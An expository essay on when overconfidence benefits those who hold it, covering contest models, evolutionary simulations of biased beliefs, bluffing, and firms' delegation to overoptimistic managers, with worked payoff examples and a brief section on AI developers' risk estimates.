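# The strategic value of overconfidence in contests and races

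## Overconfidence, contests and commitment: the basic ideas

Overconfidence is a belief about one's own ability, rank, knowledge or safety that is more favourable than the evidence warrants. Researchers have mostly studied the harm it causes and have blamed it for failed businesses, stock market bubbles and wars. In a smaller body of theory, they study when the error helps the person who makes it.

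Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to enter a new market worth $10 million. If only one enters, it takes the whole market. If both enter, they fight at a cost of $4 million each, and the stronger firm wins. Firm A is weaker, but neither firm can judge the other's strength exactly. If A correctly judges that it is weaker, it stays out and earns nothing. If it wrongly thinks it is stronger, it enters, and sometimes firm B overrates A and stays out, leaving A the full $10 million. A's mistake is profitable on average if B stays out more than two times in seven. The payoffs follow *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009), whose model shows how such a bias could spread through a population. If A knew how often B stayed out, it could calculate whether to enter without any false belief about its strength, but overconfidence leads it to enter without that calculation.

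If B instead stays away only one time in five, the overconfident A still wins a fifth of the time, where an accurate A would never win, but it loses $1.2 million on average. Much of the confusion about the value of overconfidence comes from treating winning more often as the same as ending up better off. A's overconfidence has these effects even if B doesn't know what A believes, and displaying that belief can have separate effects.

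In economics, a contest is a competition in which players spend effort they cannot recover and each player's chance of winning depends on everyone's effort. Patent races, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars are all examples.

### Three mistakes with one name

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking you are better than you are, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher than you do, as when she believes her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your estimates are right. When researchers ask people questions such as how long the Nile is, and have them give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answers, the ranges contain the answers less than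 half the time.

The errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe that they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they adjust both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and adjust the estimate of others more. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, but it is very hard and she scores two, as does everyone else. She might reasonably estimate her own score at three and the others' at four. She would then have overestimated her score but underplaced herself. By the same logic, a firm attempting something very difficult can overestimate its own work and still expect to lose the race.

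Overconfidence is also easy to mistake for a taste for risk, because both can lead a person to accept the same bet. Suppose a bet costs $50 and has a 40% chance of paying $100. A person who enjoys gambling may accept it knowing the odds, while an overconfident person accepts it because she thinks her chance is 60%. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence on whether company founders like risk more than other people do, and finds it mixed. In one study it describes, 700 Chinese entrepreneurs and 200 other people chose between risky and safe options for real money, and the two groups made similar choices. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) compares countries and finds that the share of people who say they have the ability to start a business predicted entrepreneurship better than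 the measures of risk appetite did. That is only a correlation, and some of those people may well be right about their ability.

Bluffing differs from overconfidence because a bluffer shows confidence he lacks, so his belief may be accurate. Strategic projection is a broader term for any display of confidence that a person puts on to influence others, whatever he privately believes.

Optimism about the world at large is a separate bias, which Heger and Papageorge (2015) isolated in the laboratory in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*. Their 125 subjects guessed the chance of drawing white balls from a jar whose contents they could see. In one round, white balls also brought a better chance of extra money. A subject whose guess then rose was optimistic, since nothing she did could affect the draw. In another round, each correct answer to an IQ question added a white ball, and subjects guessed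 without learning whether they had answered correctly, so an inflated guess revealed an inflated view of their own performance. The two biases tended to occur in the same people. If the researchers had ignored optimism, they would have misclassified 30% of their observations as over- or underconfident. Some game theorists use "optimism" to mean an exaggerated view of what one's own actions achieve, which is overestimation.

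### Why most people can think themselves above average

In a much-cited 1981 survey, 77% of Swedish subjects rated themselves safer than the median driver, although only half of drivers can be. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* that this result does not show that many of the subjects were fooling themselves.

The earlier working paper, Benoît and Dubra (2007), *Overconfidence?*, gives an example. A population contains equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers. In any one period a bad driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a middling driver with probability 2/5, and a good driver never. At first nobody knows which type they are. After one period, three-fifths of all drivers have had no accident. Each of them can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate a 5/9 chance of being good, 1/3 of being middling and 1/9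 of being bad. So 60% of the population should rate themselves better than average, and nobody has made a mistake. Averaged over the whole population, including the 40% who had accidents, beliefs still assign a probability of one-third to each type.

Showing real error takes more detailed data. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives a simple test. If a share x of people each believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top y, their beliefs can all be rational only if q times x is no greater than y. In the 1981 survey, 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the top 30%. If each meant "at least an even chance" and these beliefs were rational, at least 41% of drivers would have to be in the top 30%, which is impossible. The paper also reports two experiments with easy quizzes that found overplacement that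 rational updating could not explain, though not on every test. It cites two other sound studies that found such overplacement and two that did not.

Older experimental designs cannot establish whether people overestimate themselves. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, Protte (2025) had people vote on whether a bonus should go to the top half of scorers in a test or to the winners of a lottery with the same 50% odds. Nearly three-quarters preferred the test. A group of entirely rational people could have voted this way, because three-quarters of them can each have at least a 50% chance of reaching the top half without the group's average chance exceeding 50% (half of three-quarters is only 37.5%). Some also seem to have chosen the test because they wanted control over the outcome, which is a preference and not a misjudgement. Similarly, a founder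 who sounds more confident than her peers may have received good news that they have not.

### How a belief can move a rival

Game theory studies situations in which each player's earnings depend on what the others do. For example, two firms each choose how many units to make, and the profit on every unit is 12 minus their combined output (a special case of the model in Heifetz and Spiegel, *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, 2001).

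A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the rival does. For example, A might earn most by making 5 units if B makes 2, but by making 4 if B makes 4.

An equilibrium is a set of actions in which everyone plays a best response, so no player gains by changing alone. In the example's equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16.

Actions are strategic substitutes if one player doing more makes the other want to do less, as with output here. They are strategic complements if one player doing more makes the other want to do more too, as when two firms match each other's price rises.

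A player commits by becoming bound to a course of action in a way that changes what rivals choose to do. Whatever binds the player is a commitment device, which can be a signed contract or even a mistaken belief.

Suppose A overrates its own product and thinks each unit will earn 3 more than it really does. B knows the truth and knows what A thinks. A now makes 6 units, and B's best response is to cut back to 3. Profit per unit is 3, so A earns 18, more than the 16 it earned when it valued its product correctly, and B earns 9. *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2005) splits the result into a direct effect, through the player's own actions, and an indirect effect, through the rival's. It traces the general idea back to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960. The direct effect here is a loss, because A would have made 5.5 units and earned only 13.75 if B had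 stayed at 4, so all of A's gain comes from B cutting its output.

Heller and Winter (2020) explain in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* that such a retreat requires the holder to stick to the belief and rivals to respond to the behaviour it produces. B has no reason to retreat if it cannot tell that A is overconfident, or if it expects A to correct its belief before production starts.

What if B is overconfident as well? The table gives true profits, A's first.

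| | B accurate | B overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| A accurate | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| A overconfident | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better with one action whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both take it than if neither does. Firms do not choose their beliefs directly, but they can still end up in the bottom right-hand corner if owners hire whichever sort of manager earns more.

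A player's absolute payoff is what it actually earns, and its relative payoff is what it earns compared with its rivals. Overconfidence can raise the relative payoff while lowering the absolute one. If A overrates its product by 9 instead of 3, and B is accurate, A makes 10 units and B makes 1. A then earns 10, which is ten times as much as B but less than the 16 it would have earned with accurate beliefs.

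Whether overconfidence helps depends on the game. When each player's action harms the other and the actions are complements, boldness provokes a fiercer reply, and Heifetz and Spiegel find that moderate pessimism does best. The companion paper *What to maximize if you must* (2007) proves that in almost every game some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it, but the useful distortion may be pessimism rather than overconfidence.

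### Four ways a false belief could pay

A false belief may make its holder bolder. In the model of Howes and colleagues, entrepreneurs search for good ideas, pay for every moment of searching, and keep the best thing they have found. All face the same odds, but each believes that her own project is special. This belief makes them keep searching for longer after bad news, so they end with better discoveries, and the most successful pull further ahead of the rest. But it must leave each entrepreneur worse off on average after costs, because she searches for longer than the true odds justify and is too small to affect anyone else. Boldness more clearly helps its holder if confidence itself improves performance. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2003) starts from evidence that fear of failure makes people shake and lose concentration on stage, at school or in sport.

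The output example follows the second route, through the behaviour of rivals. This route can also affect whether rivals enter a contest at all. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contests in which each player's chance of winning is that player's share of total effective effort. Two equally able players who make the same effort each have a one-half chance of winning, but a player who thinks his effort counts double puts his own chance at two-thirds. The players know how confident the others are and agree to disagree about whether that confidence is justified. In some cases, the presence of overconfident players is enough to keep players with accurate beliefs about themselves from entering.

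Confidence may also persuade third parties such as investors, voters or recruits, who cannot measure ability directly and judge it by how sure a person seems. Protte cites research suggesting that overconfident people can seem more competent than people who actually are. Because third parties respond to the confidence they see, a good actor could benefit without being overconfident. Sincere belief adds an advantage only if it makes the display easier to keep up or harder to see through.

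Finally, a belief can spread because people copy winners. Heifetz and Spiegel assume that attitudes with higher payoffs spread, whether through imitation, upbringing or biology. If people copy whoever does better on average, a bias can spread only if it raises average payoffs through one of the other routes. But in practice people often copy the most visible successes. In the model of Howes and colleagues, overconfidence makes the highest payoffs higher, so people who study only the top performers could become overconfident even where it costs the typical overconfident person money.

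### Confidence in one's control over a technology

Catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. A developer's estimate of that risk is partly an estimate of its own skill, because the risk depends on whether its engineers can control a powerful system and would notice in time if they were failing. Moore and Healy's definition of overestimation covers a person's level of control as well as performance. Johnson and Fowler count an illusion of control and a sense of invulnerability among the forms of overconfidence. They predict that the bias will be especially common with new or complex technologies, if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of competing. A developer that puts the risk from its own system at 1% when the true figure is 10% has therefore made the same kind of mistake as the student who thought she had five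 answers right.

A developer's low estimate of the risk, say 1%, is a mistake only if the true risk is higher, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. It is also unclear from psychological research which way the error is likely to run. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their control mainly when they have little of it, which suggests complacency about a technology that nobody fully understands. But they also report that people overestimate many rare dangers, such as terrorist attacks.

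A risk estimate that is certainly too low can have several causes. A chief executive who puts the risk at 1% may overrate her engineers. She may be optimistic about the world and think the technology harmless whoever builds it. She may think other companies' systems are dangerous and her own are safe, which is overplacement if hers are no safer. Or she may privately believe the risk is 10% and say 1% because investors are listening. A competitor who says 10% and builds just as fast may hold no false beliefs and simply be more willing to gamble.

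## How overconfidence can evolve in fights over resources

The example of two firms and one market is a simple case of a general model by Johnson and Fowler, in which the two players could also be animals, armies or litigants.

### The model

Each player has a capability, a number that measures its strength in a fight. Each decides whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one player claims the prize, it takes it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the more capable player takes the prize. If neither does, neither gets it.

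Players misjudge each other. In the simplest version of the model, a rival looks stronger than it is by an amount e half the time, and weaker by e the other half. A player may also misjudge itself, by adding a bias k to its own capability. An unbiased player has a k of zero, an overconfident player has a positive k and an underconfident player a negative one. Everyone follows the same rule, which is to claim the prize if you think you are stronger than your rival. In symbols, a player claims if

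own capability + k > rival's capability ± e.

Its average payoff is then

P(win a fight) × (r − c) − P(lose a fight) × c + P(claim unopposed) × r.

Biologists call this payoff fitness. Types that earn more become more common, either because they leave more offspring or because others copy them.

Suppose the prize is worth 2, a fight costs 1 and the rival is unbiased. What a player earns on average depends on the true gap in strength:

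| The player is really | Unbiased (k = 0) | Overconfident (k = e) |
|---|---|---|
| stronger by 1.5e | 2 | 2 |
| stronger by 0.5e | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| weaker by 0.5e | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| weaker by 1.5e | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose one player is stronger than its rival by half the size of an error in judging strength. The rival claims the resource only when it underestimates the player, which happens half the time. If the player claims, it therefore gets 2 without a fight half the time and 1 after a fight the other half, for an average of 1.5. An unbiased player earns only 0.75 on average, because the rival looks stronger half the time and the player then doesn't claim. An overconfident player always claims, so it averages 1.5.

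Against a rival who is stronger by one and a half errors, an unbiased player always stays out. The overconfident player claims whenever it underestimates the rival, and then loses a fight it had no chance of winning, which lowers its average payoff by 0.5. In the other two rows, the bias doesn't change what the player does. So overconfidence gains 0.75 in some matches and loses 0.5 in others. The gains are also more frequent if capability follows a bell curve, because narrow gaps in strength are then more common than wide ones.

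If prizes are valuable enough, players settle on a bias of exactly e, the most by which they can overrate a rival. A stronger player can mistake itself for the weaker one only by overrating its rival, so a bias of k = e ensures that it never avoids a fight it would win. Any further bias only adds claims against stronger rivals. Some of these claims win the prize while rivals are unbiased, because a stronger rival sometimes stays out. But once everyone has a bias of e, stronger rivals never back down, and each extra claim loses c. Players therefore become more overconfident the worse they are at judging each other.

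### When overconfidence takes over

If the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight (r/c above 3/2), the only stable population is one in which everyone has a bias of e. A population is stable if no newcomer with a different bias can earn more than the residents.

The figure of 3/2 comes from comparing a resident with an underconfident newcomer whose k is −e. The two behave differently only when the gap in strength between the player and its rival is less than 2e. If the player is stronger, the resident always claims and the newcomer claims half the time. The rival contests half of all claims, so each claim is worth r − c/2 on average, and the resident's additional claims gain it an average of r/2 − c/4. If the player is weaker, the newcomer never claims. The resident claims half the time and loses c whenever it does, because the rival always claims, so it loses c/2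 on average. Both situations are equally likely, so the resident does better if r/2 − c/4 is greater than c/2, which means that r/c is greater than 3/2.

When r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident players (k = e) can coexist with underconfident ones (k = −e). The overconfident share is (3r − c)/(r + 2c), which is two-thirds when the prize is worth as much as a fight costs. A population of unbiased players can also be stable in this range, but only if their errors about each other are small. When r/c is below 1/3, all players may be underconfident (k = −e), or, if errors are moderate, unbiased players may coexist with players who underrate themselves by 2e.

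Real misjudgements vary in size, so Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors followed a normal distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare. Populations became overconfident when r/c was above about 0.7 and underconfident when it was below, and accurate self-assessment survived only at that threshold. Overconfidence can therefore spread even when a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, because players often take the prize without a fight. The threshold stayed at about 0.7 when three players competed, but fell to 0.45 when a fight harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser.

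### What the players earn once it has spread

Overconfident players can take over a population and leave everyone in it poorer. Suppose again that r is 2 and c is 1, that capability follows a normal distribution, and that e equals the standard deviation of the gap in strength between two players. The payoff formula then gives these averages for the player named on the left:

| | Unbiased rival | Overconfident rival |
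|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident player | 0.85 | 0.52 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between firms that overrate their products, although here the rival doesn't know about the bias and doesn't respond to it. Overconfident players fight in 48% of their meetings, compared with 17% for unbiased players. But unbiased players waste 17% of prizes, while overconfident players waste none. With errors of this size, everyone gains from the shared bias if the prize is worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of a fight, because the saved prizes then outweigh the extra fighting.

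The model counts payoffs only for the two players and assumes that they bear all the harm when they choose to fight. It leaves out harm to anyone who didn't claim the prize, such as civilians in a war.

Unlimited confidence does worse than a moderate bias. Biologists' standard model of animal fighting, the Hawk-Dove game, has only two types. Hawks fight until they win or are seriously injured, while Doves display and retreat if the rival attacks. If the benefit of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury, Hawks take over. Otherwise, the two types coexist. The game helps explain why animals with dangerous horns or teeth seldom kill each other. Johnson and Fowler reproduce a version of it by allowing only infinitely overconfident players, who always claim the prize, and infinitely underconfident ones, who never do. A player with a bias of e can invade any stable mixture of the two. It wins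 every fight that a Hawk would win, because it always claims when it is stronger, but it loses fewer fights because it stays out when a rival looks far too strong. It also takes many of the prizes that Doves don't claim.

### Does the belief have to be false?

Much of the result depends on the rule that all the players follow, which is to claim the prize only when they think they are stronger. Players who follow this rule ignore both the size of the prize and the chance that the rival will stay out. When the prize is large, they therefore claim it too rarely, and overconfidence helps by making them claim it more often. A better rule might achieve this without any false belief.

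van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, raised this point in a commentary on the model. A perfectly rational player, they noted, may choose to fight rivals who seem slightly stronger. The numbers above show how. Suppose the rival looks stronger by half an error. Either the player has overrated the rival and is really stronger by half an error, or it has underrated the rival and is really weaker by one and a half. Against an unbiased rival, a claim earns 1.5 on average in the first case and loses 1 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, claiming is worth 0.25, so the player claims. (The odds are actually better than that, since narrow gaps are more common.) An overconfident player with k = e would do exactly the same thing, but the calculating player has no illusions about its own strength.

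Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that a calculating player with the right attitude to risk would behave in the same way as an overconfident one. But they argue that the calculating player would need to know the value of the prize, how much a fight would harm it, how often rivals make claims, its own chance of winning given what it sees, and how large its errors tend to be, while an overconfident player needs only a rough comparison of strength.

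Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, thought that explanations of this kind still lacked something crucial. They distinguished cognitive biases, roughly distorted beliefs, from outcome biases, roughly distorted behaviour. Behaviour that is biased in their sense is always worse than the best available, but a distorted belief can be part of the best available design. An explanation therefore has to show why evolution would reach good behaviour through a false belief. They suggested that biologists study how the machinery that produces behaviour evolved and what limits it imposes.

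*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) defends false beliefs with error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, it is better to make the less harmful one often in order to avoid the other. Engineers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because a false alarm is a nuisance and a missed fire can kill. When prizes are large, losing an occasional fight does less harm than leaving a prize to a weaker rival.

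A smoke alarm, however, has a low trigger point but no beliefs. The calculating player also has a low trigger point, so the comparison supports biased action without showing that anyone needs a biased belief. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and offer four reasons why evolution might have produced the belief anyway. A biased belief could use fewer of the brain's resources than a calculation, and it could be faster. It might have been easier to evolve from existing mental machinery. And because natural selection works through small improvements, it can get stuck on a good solution when reaching a better one would mean getting worse first.

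These reasons explain how a false belief could have evolved, but they aren't evidence that it did. The paper also points out, correctly, that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning, but poor reasoning doesn't necessarily produce errors that benefit the reasoner. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, had already complained that the theory was vague about what counts as a bias. In their model, departures from rational belief can be beneficial when something limits a person's ability to update rationally. The case for a useful false belief therefore depends on how severe those limits are, and nobody has measured that for the fights in Johnson and Fowler's model.

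Error management can also favour pessimism. An animal loses less by fleeing from a harmless noise and missing a meal than by ignoring a predator and being killed. *The evolution of error* cites a 1992 model in which animals that overestimated the risk from predators died less often than animals that judged it correctly. The theory predicts boldness or fear depending on which mistake does more harm, and it usually predicts fear when boldness could be fatal.

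Calculation and bias do lead to different behaviour when the stakes change. Suppose the cost of a fight rises from 1 to 4, the prize stays at 2, and the rival again looks stronger by half an error. A claim now earns nothing on average if the player is actually stronger, and loses 4 if it is weaker. The calculating player therefore stops claiming, while a player with a fixed bias keeps claiming, at least until selection or experience removes the bias. Johnson and Fowler suspect that something similar has happened to people. If prizes were large and the costs of fighting small during most of human evolution, we may have inherited an overconfidence that now does harm in settings such as modern war.

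That history is a guess, and the model fits equally well with ancestors who faced damaging fights and became underconfident. *Overconfidence is universal?*, a 2018 study of four populations, questioned whether people are overconfident everywhere. It found that overconfidence varied systematically with the subject, how much people knew about the task, and their incentives. A single inherited bias of fixed size would not produce that pattern, but habits learned separately for each kind of contest might. Johnson and Fowler's model allows for learning as well as inheritance.

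### Overconfident states in a simulated war

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) went beyond a single meeting between two players and simulated 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. When judging its chances in a war, each state multiplied its own resources by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 thought it had twice the resources it really had. The typical state started with an unbiased factor of 1, while some started higher and others lower. All states saw their neighbours' true strength.

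In each round, a state collected income from its provinces and judged which neighbour it was most likely to beat. It attacked if it put its chance of winning above 50%. The two states' true resources determined the actual odds, and the winner took a province from the loser. Provinces that lost their capital became independent states with the same confidence factor as before.

Overconfident states usually took over, even though the additional wars they started were all against stronger opponents. Most runs ended with a single state, and in one typical run the winning type overrated its resources about fourfold. The median surviving confidence factor was above 1 in all 162 tested combinations of map size, number of states and other settings, and it averaged 1.6, but states with extreme overconfidence did badly.

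Part of the explanation is what the paper calls the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, so more of them win several early on, grow, and have more resources for the next war. They also benefit when several states attack the same weak neighbour at once, which often happens without planning and forces the victim to split its defences. An attacker cannot foresee this when it estimates its odds, so an otherwise accurate state underestimates its chances of winning.

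Whether overconfidence helps also depends on the threshold for attacking. Suppose states attack only when they think their chance of winning is above 70%. An accurate state then passes up wars that it would win 60% of the time, while a moderately overconfident state fights them. If the threshold is below 50%, states are already too ready to attack, and the simulation favours underconfidence. As in the two-player model, the false belief helps partly because it offsets a poor rule for deciding when to fight.

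Overconfidence can produce the biggest winners without helping people on average. Van Veelen and Nowak point out that people who overrate their skill at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners still come from among them. The simulated states differ because the amount of land is fixed and nearly every state disappears whatever it believes. A type of state that supplies more than its share of the final winners therefore also ends up with more land on average.

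That holds when the only loss in war is the land that changes hands. When the researchers made every war also destroy resources, the survivors' confidence fell as the damage rose, and overconfidence prevailed only while wars did fairly little damage. They do not argue that overconfidence benefits states today. They cite research which found that countries that started wars lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945. That record would result if leaders were overconfident, but also if they knew the odds and gambled.

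### Bluffing against believing

In both the two-player model and the war simulation, rivals see a player's true capability, with or without some error, but not its opinion of itself. Players therefore can't gain an advantage by making themselves look strong. Neither model shows what happens when players can exaggerate their capability to others as well as to themselves.

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models overconfidence and bluffing evolving together. Each player has a real ability, to which it adds its overconfidence when judging itself and its bluffing when displaying itself to others. All three values normally range from 0 to 1. A player claims the prize if its inflated view of itself exceeds its rival's inflated display, though the model can also make all players more or less inclined to fight. Real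 ability decides any fight. Players compete with their neighbours on a network and tend to copy those who earn more. They copy bluffing and overconfidence separately, so one can spread without the other.

Bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence. When there was no penalty for exaggeration, the players who bluffed least disappeared first, and highly overconfident players took over only later. Bluffing benefits players immediately by keeping rivals away, while overconfidence leads them into fights that they sometimes lose.

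Once everybody bluffs, though, overconfidence becomes more useful. Suppose all rivals overstate their ability by 0.8. A player that sees itself accurately and believes their displays will back down from rivals much weaker than itself. If it also overrates itself by 0.8, the two exaggerations cancel and it makes the right comparison. A player that knew everyone was bluffing could do just as well without overrating itself, by subtracting 0.8 from each display. The model doesn't allow this, so it probably overstates how far bluffing would spread among people who can learn to discount it.

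In this model, defeat is the main restraint on exaggeration. With some probability, a player who loses a fight drops to the lowest levels of bluffing and overconfidence in the population. When this happened after every defeat and players were strongly inclined to fight, overconfidence almost vanished. Bluffing was harder to remove, especially where each player had many neighbours. The most able players bluffed the most and were the most overconfident, because they usually won their fights and so rarely suffered this drop. An impressive display is therefore some evidence of real ability, even though it is exaggerated.

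Players in this model can display any level of ability regardless of what they believe about themselves, so believing a bluff doesn't make it more convincing. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that real people do bluff better when they have deceived themselves, because they show fewer signs of lying. If he is right, overconfidence would be more advantageous in populations where bluffing is advantageous than Li and colleagues found.

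## Overconfident managers and traders as a commitment against rivals

In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence helps even though rivals don't know about it. It can also help because a rival knows about it and gives way. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found this effect between two traders who each have private information about an asset's value.

The mistake here is overprecision. In a simplified version, two investment funds receive the same signal, which suggests that a share is worth $20 more than its price. The signal is noisy, so a fund that judged it correctly would expect the share to be worth only $12 more, or 60% of the gap. An overconfident fund expects $15, or 75%. Both funds want to buy, but their buying raises the price, say by $1 for every thousand shares. The true profit per share is therefore, on average, $12 minus $1 for every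 thousand shares the two funds buy in total.

The arithmetic is the same as in the opening chapter's output example. If fund A is overconfident and fund B knows it, A buys 6,000 shares and B cuts back from 4,000 to 3,000, because A's buying will close much of the gap. A then makes $18,000 instead of $16,000. After bad news, A sells too much and B again responds by selling less.

In Kyle and Wang's model, an overconfident trader can earn more than his accurate opponent and more than he would earn if he were accurate himself. Kyle and Wang compare this result to a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

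### Why an accurate manager can't do the same

An accurate manager could announce that he will make 6 units, but B would have no reason to believe him. If B did believe him and cut back to 3, the manager would earn 20.25 by making only 4.5 units, instead of 18 by making 6. An overconfident manager who thinks each unit earns 3 more than it does would still make 6, because he thinks that is the best response to 3.

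Owners can therefore gain by handing a decision to someone who sees it differently, which economists call strategic delegation. Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, takes the idea from Schelling, who pointed out that an agent with different preferences can make a threat credible when the owner could not. Earlier work on delegation mostly concerned pay. A manager with accurate beliefs will also make 6 units if the owner pays him as though every unit earned 3 more than it does. Englmaier suggests hiring an optimist where regulation or the difficulty of writing a suitable contract rules out that kind of pay.

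A manager's mistaken belief has to last until the manager can no longer change course. In Englmaier's model, managers learn the truth before they set prices but after they have spent their research budgets. Optimistic managers spend less on research because they think they are ahead. In a separate model from *Managerial optimism and investment choice* (Englmaier, 2010), firms invest in cutting their costs and then compete on output, and owners again want overoptimistic managers.

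### How much overconfidence is best

Suppose A's manager overrates the profit on each unit by k and B's manager is accurate. A then earns (12 − k)(12 + 2k)/9. This is more than the 16 it earns without bias for any k between 0 and 6, and it peaks at 18 when k is 3. With a bias of 3, A produces what it would choose if it could commit to its output before B did. A larger bias makes B cut its output further, but A produces so much that its own profit falls below the peak.

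A small bias by itself barely lowers A's profit. If k is 0.3, A loses about 0.02 when B doesn't respond but gains 0.38 when B does. *What to maximize if you must* builds its general result on this difference. An accurate player is already at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is flat, so a slight mistake has little effect on its profit. The effect of the rival's reaction need not be so small.

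If B's manager also overrates the profit on each unit, by m, the best bias for A's manager is (12 − m)/4. B's owner faces the same choice, so in equilibrium both biases are 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if both managers were accurate. But if only A's owner switched to an accurate manager, A would make 3.2 units and earn just 10.24. Kyle and Wang find the same prisoner's dilemma between funds, for some parameter values, and conclude that overconfidence can persist in the long run.

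Firms that merely copied success would arrive at 2.4, by a result that Heifetz and colleagues prove for a broad class of games. Suppose the biases in a population range from 0 to 3. Against any rival in that range, the best bias lies between 2.25 and 3, so managers with smaller biases earn less and become rare. Once they are gone, the best bias lies between 2.25 and about 2.44, and the range keeps narrowing until only 2.4 is left.

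Owners who could act together would want conservative managers, not overconfident ones. In *Hiring Biased Managers*, Lee, Wang and Wu (2025) show that owners also hire conservative managers if they follow a rule inspired by Kant and choose the manager they would want every owner to choose. In the output example, each owner would pick a manager who underrates the profit on a unit by 3, and each firm would then make 3 units and earn 18.

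Even the advantage of being the only overconfident firm can disappear if the bias is too large. In *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry* (Pires and Santos-Pinto, 2020), two firms have either low or high costs, with equal probability, and each decides whether to commit to an output early or wait. Low-cost firms commit early, which puts pressure on a rival that has waited. One manager sometimes mistakes high costs for low ones. If he makes this mistake in 20% of the cases where his costs are high, he thinks his costs are low 60% of the time instead of 50%, and he moves first more often. But he also produces more than his true costs justify, so he gains overall only if the difference between high and low costs is small. If he is very overconfident, low-cost firms no longer all commit early, because a low-cost rival that judges its own costs correctly would do better to wait.

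### When firms compete on price

The result can reverse if firms choose prices instead of quantities. Prices are typically strategic complements, so when one firm cuts its price, its rival does too. Suppose each firm sells 12 units when their prices are equal, plus two more for every dollar by which it undercuts its rival, and each unit costs $4 to make. The table shows what happens when firm B's manager is accurate and firm A's may not be.

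| A's manager | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is accurate | $10 | $10 | $72 | $72 |
| thinks a unit costs $1 | $8 | $9 | $56 | $50 |
| thinks A would sell 18 units at equal prices | $12 | $11 | $80 | $98 |

If A's manager overrates his control over costs, he charges too little. A still earns more than B, but $16 less than it would with an accurate manager. If both managers make this mistake, both firms charge $7 and earn $36. If A's manager instead overrates demand, he charges too much, which encourages B to raise its price too. A gains $8, but B gains more because it can undercut A and still charge more than before.

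Heifetz and colleagues give a rule that covers all these cases, at least for small biases. Selection favours a bias if the product of three signs is positive. The first sign is positive if more of the rival's action helps the player and negative if it hurts. The second is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The third is positive if the bias makes the player do more. The first two signs are both negative for output and both positive for prices, so in each case selection favours a bias that raises the manager's output or price.

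So under price competition it matters what managers are overconfident about. In *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment* (Englmaier and Reisinger, 2014), owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on price or output, whereas classic work on delegation had found that the best kind of manager depends on the type of competition. As Pires and Santos-Pinto explain, the managers in Englmaier and Reisinger's model misjudge the size of the market, not their own costs.

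Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay (2022), in *CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games*, study managers who think their product is more distinctive than it is and so underestimate how readily customers would switch to the rival's. In their main example, owners want such managers whether firms compete on output or on price. Under output competition, these managers produce too much, which hurts both firms and benefits their customers. Under price competition, they charge more, which hurts customers. No bias is profitable for a monopolist, which has no rival to influence, or for a firm in a perfectly competitive market, which is too small to influence anyone.

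Both firms can also benefit when only one of their managers is optimistic about demand. Jiang and Liu (2019) find that the two firms may then choose quality levels that are further apart, which softens price competition between them.

### Whether rivals can see the bias

If B can't tell that A is overconfident, it has no reason to produce less, and A is worse off making 5.5 units than 4. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove a general version of this objection. When players cannot observe each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members behave as they would in an equilibrium between players who care about their true payoffs. In the output example, both firms then make 4 units and overconfidence disappears.

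A firm keeps some of the advantage even if rivals see its bias only some of the time. Suppose the other firms are all accurate. They see A's bias in half of their encounters with it and otherwise assume that A is accurate too. If A knows in which encounters they see its bias, its best bias falls from 3 to about 1.4. If they see the bias only one time in ten, the best bias is about 0.3. *What to maximize if you must* examines a similar case, another in which rivals see the bias imperfectly, and a third in which players give up some of their payoff to signal it. In all three, some bias survives for almost all parameter values.

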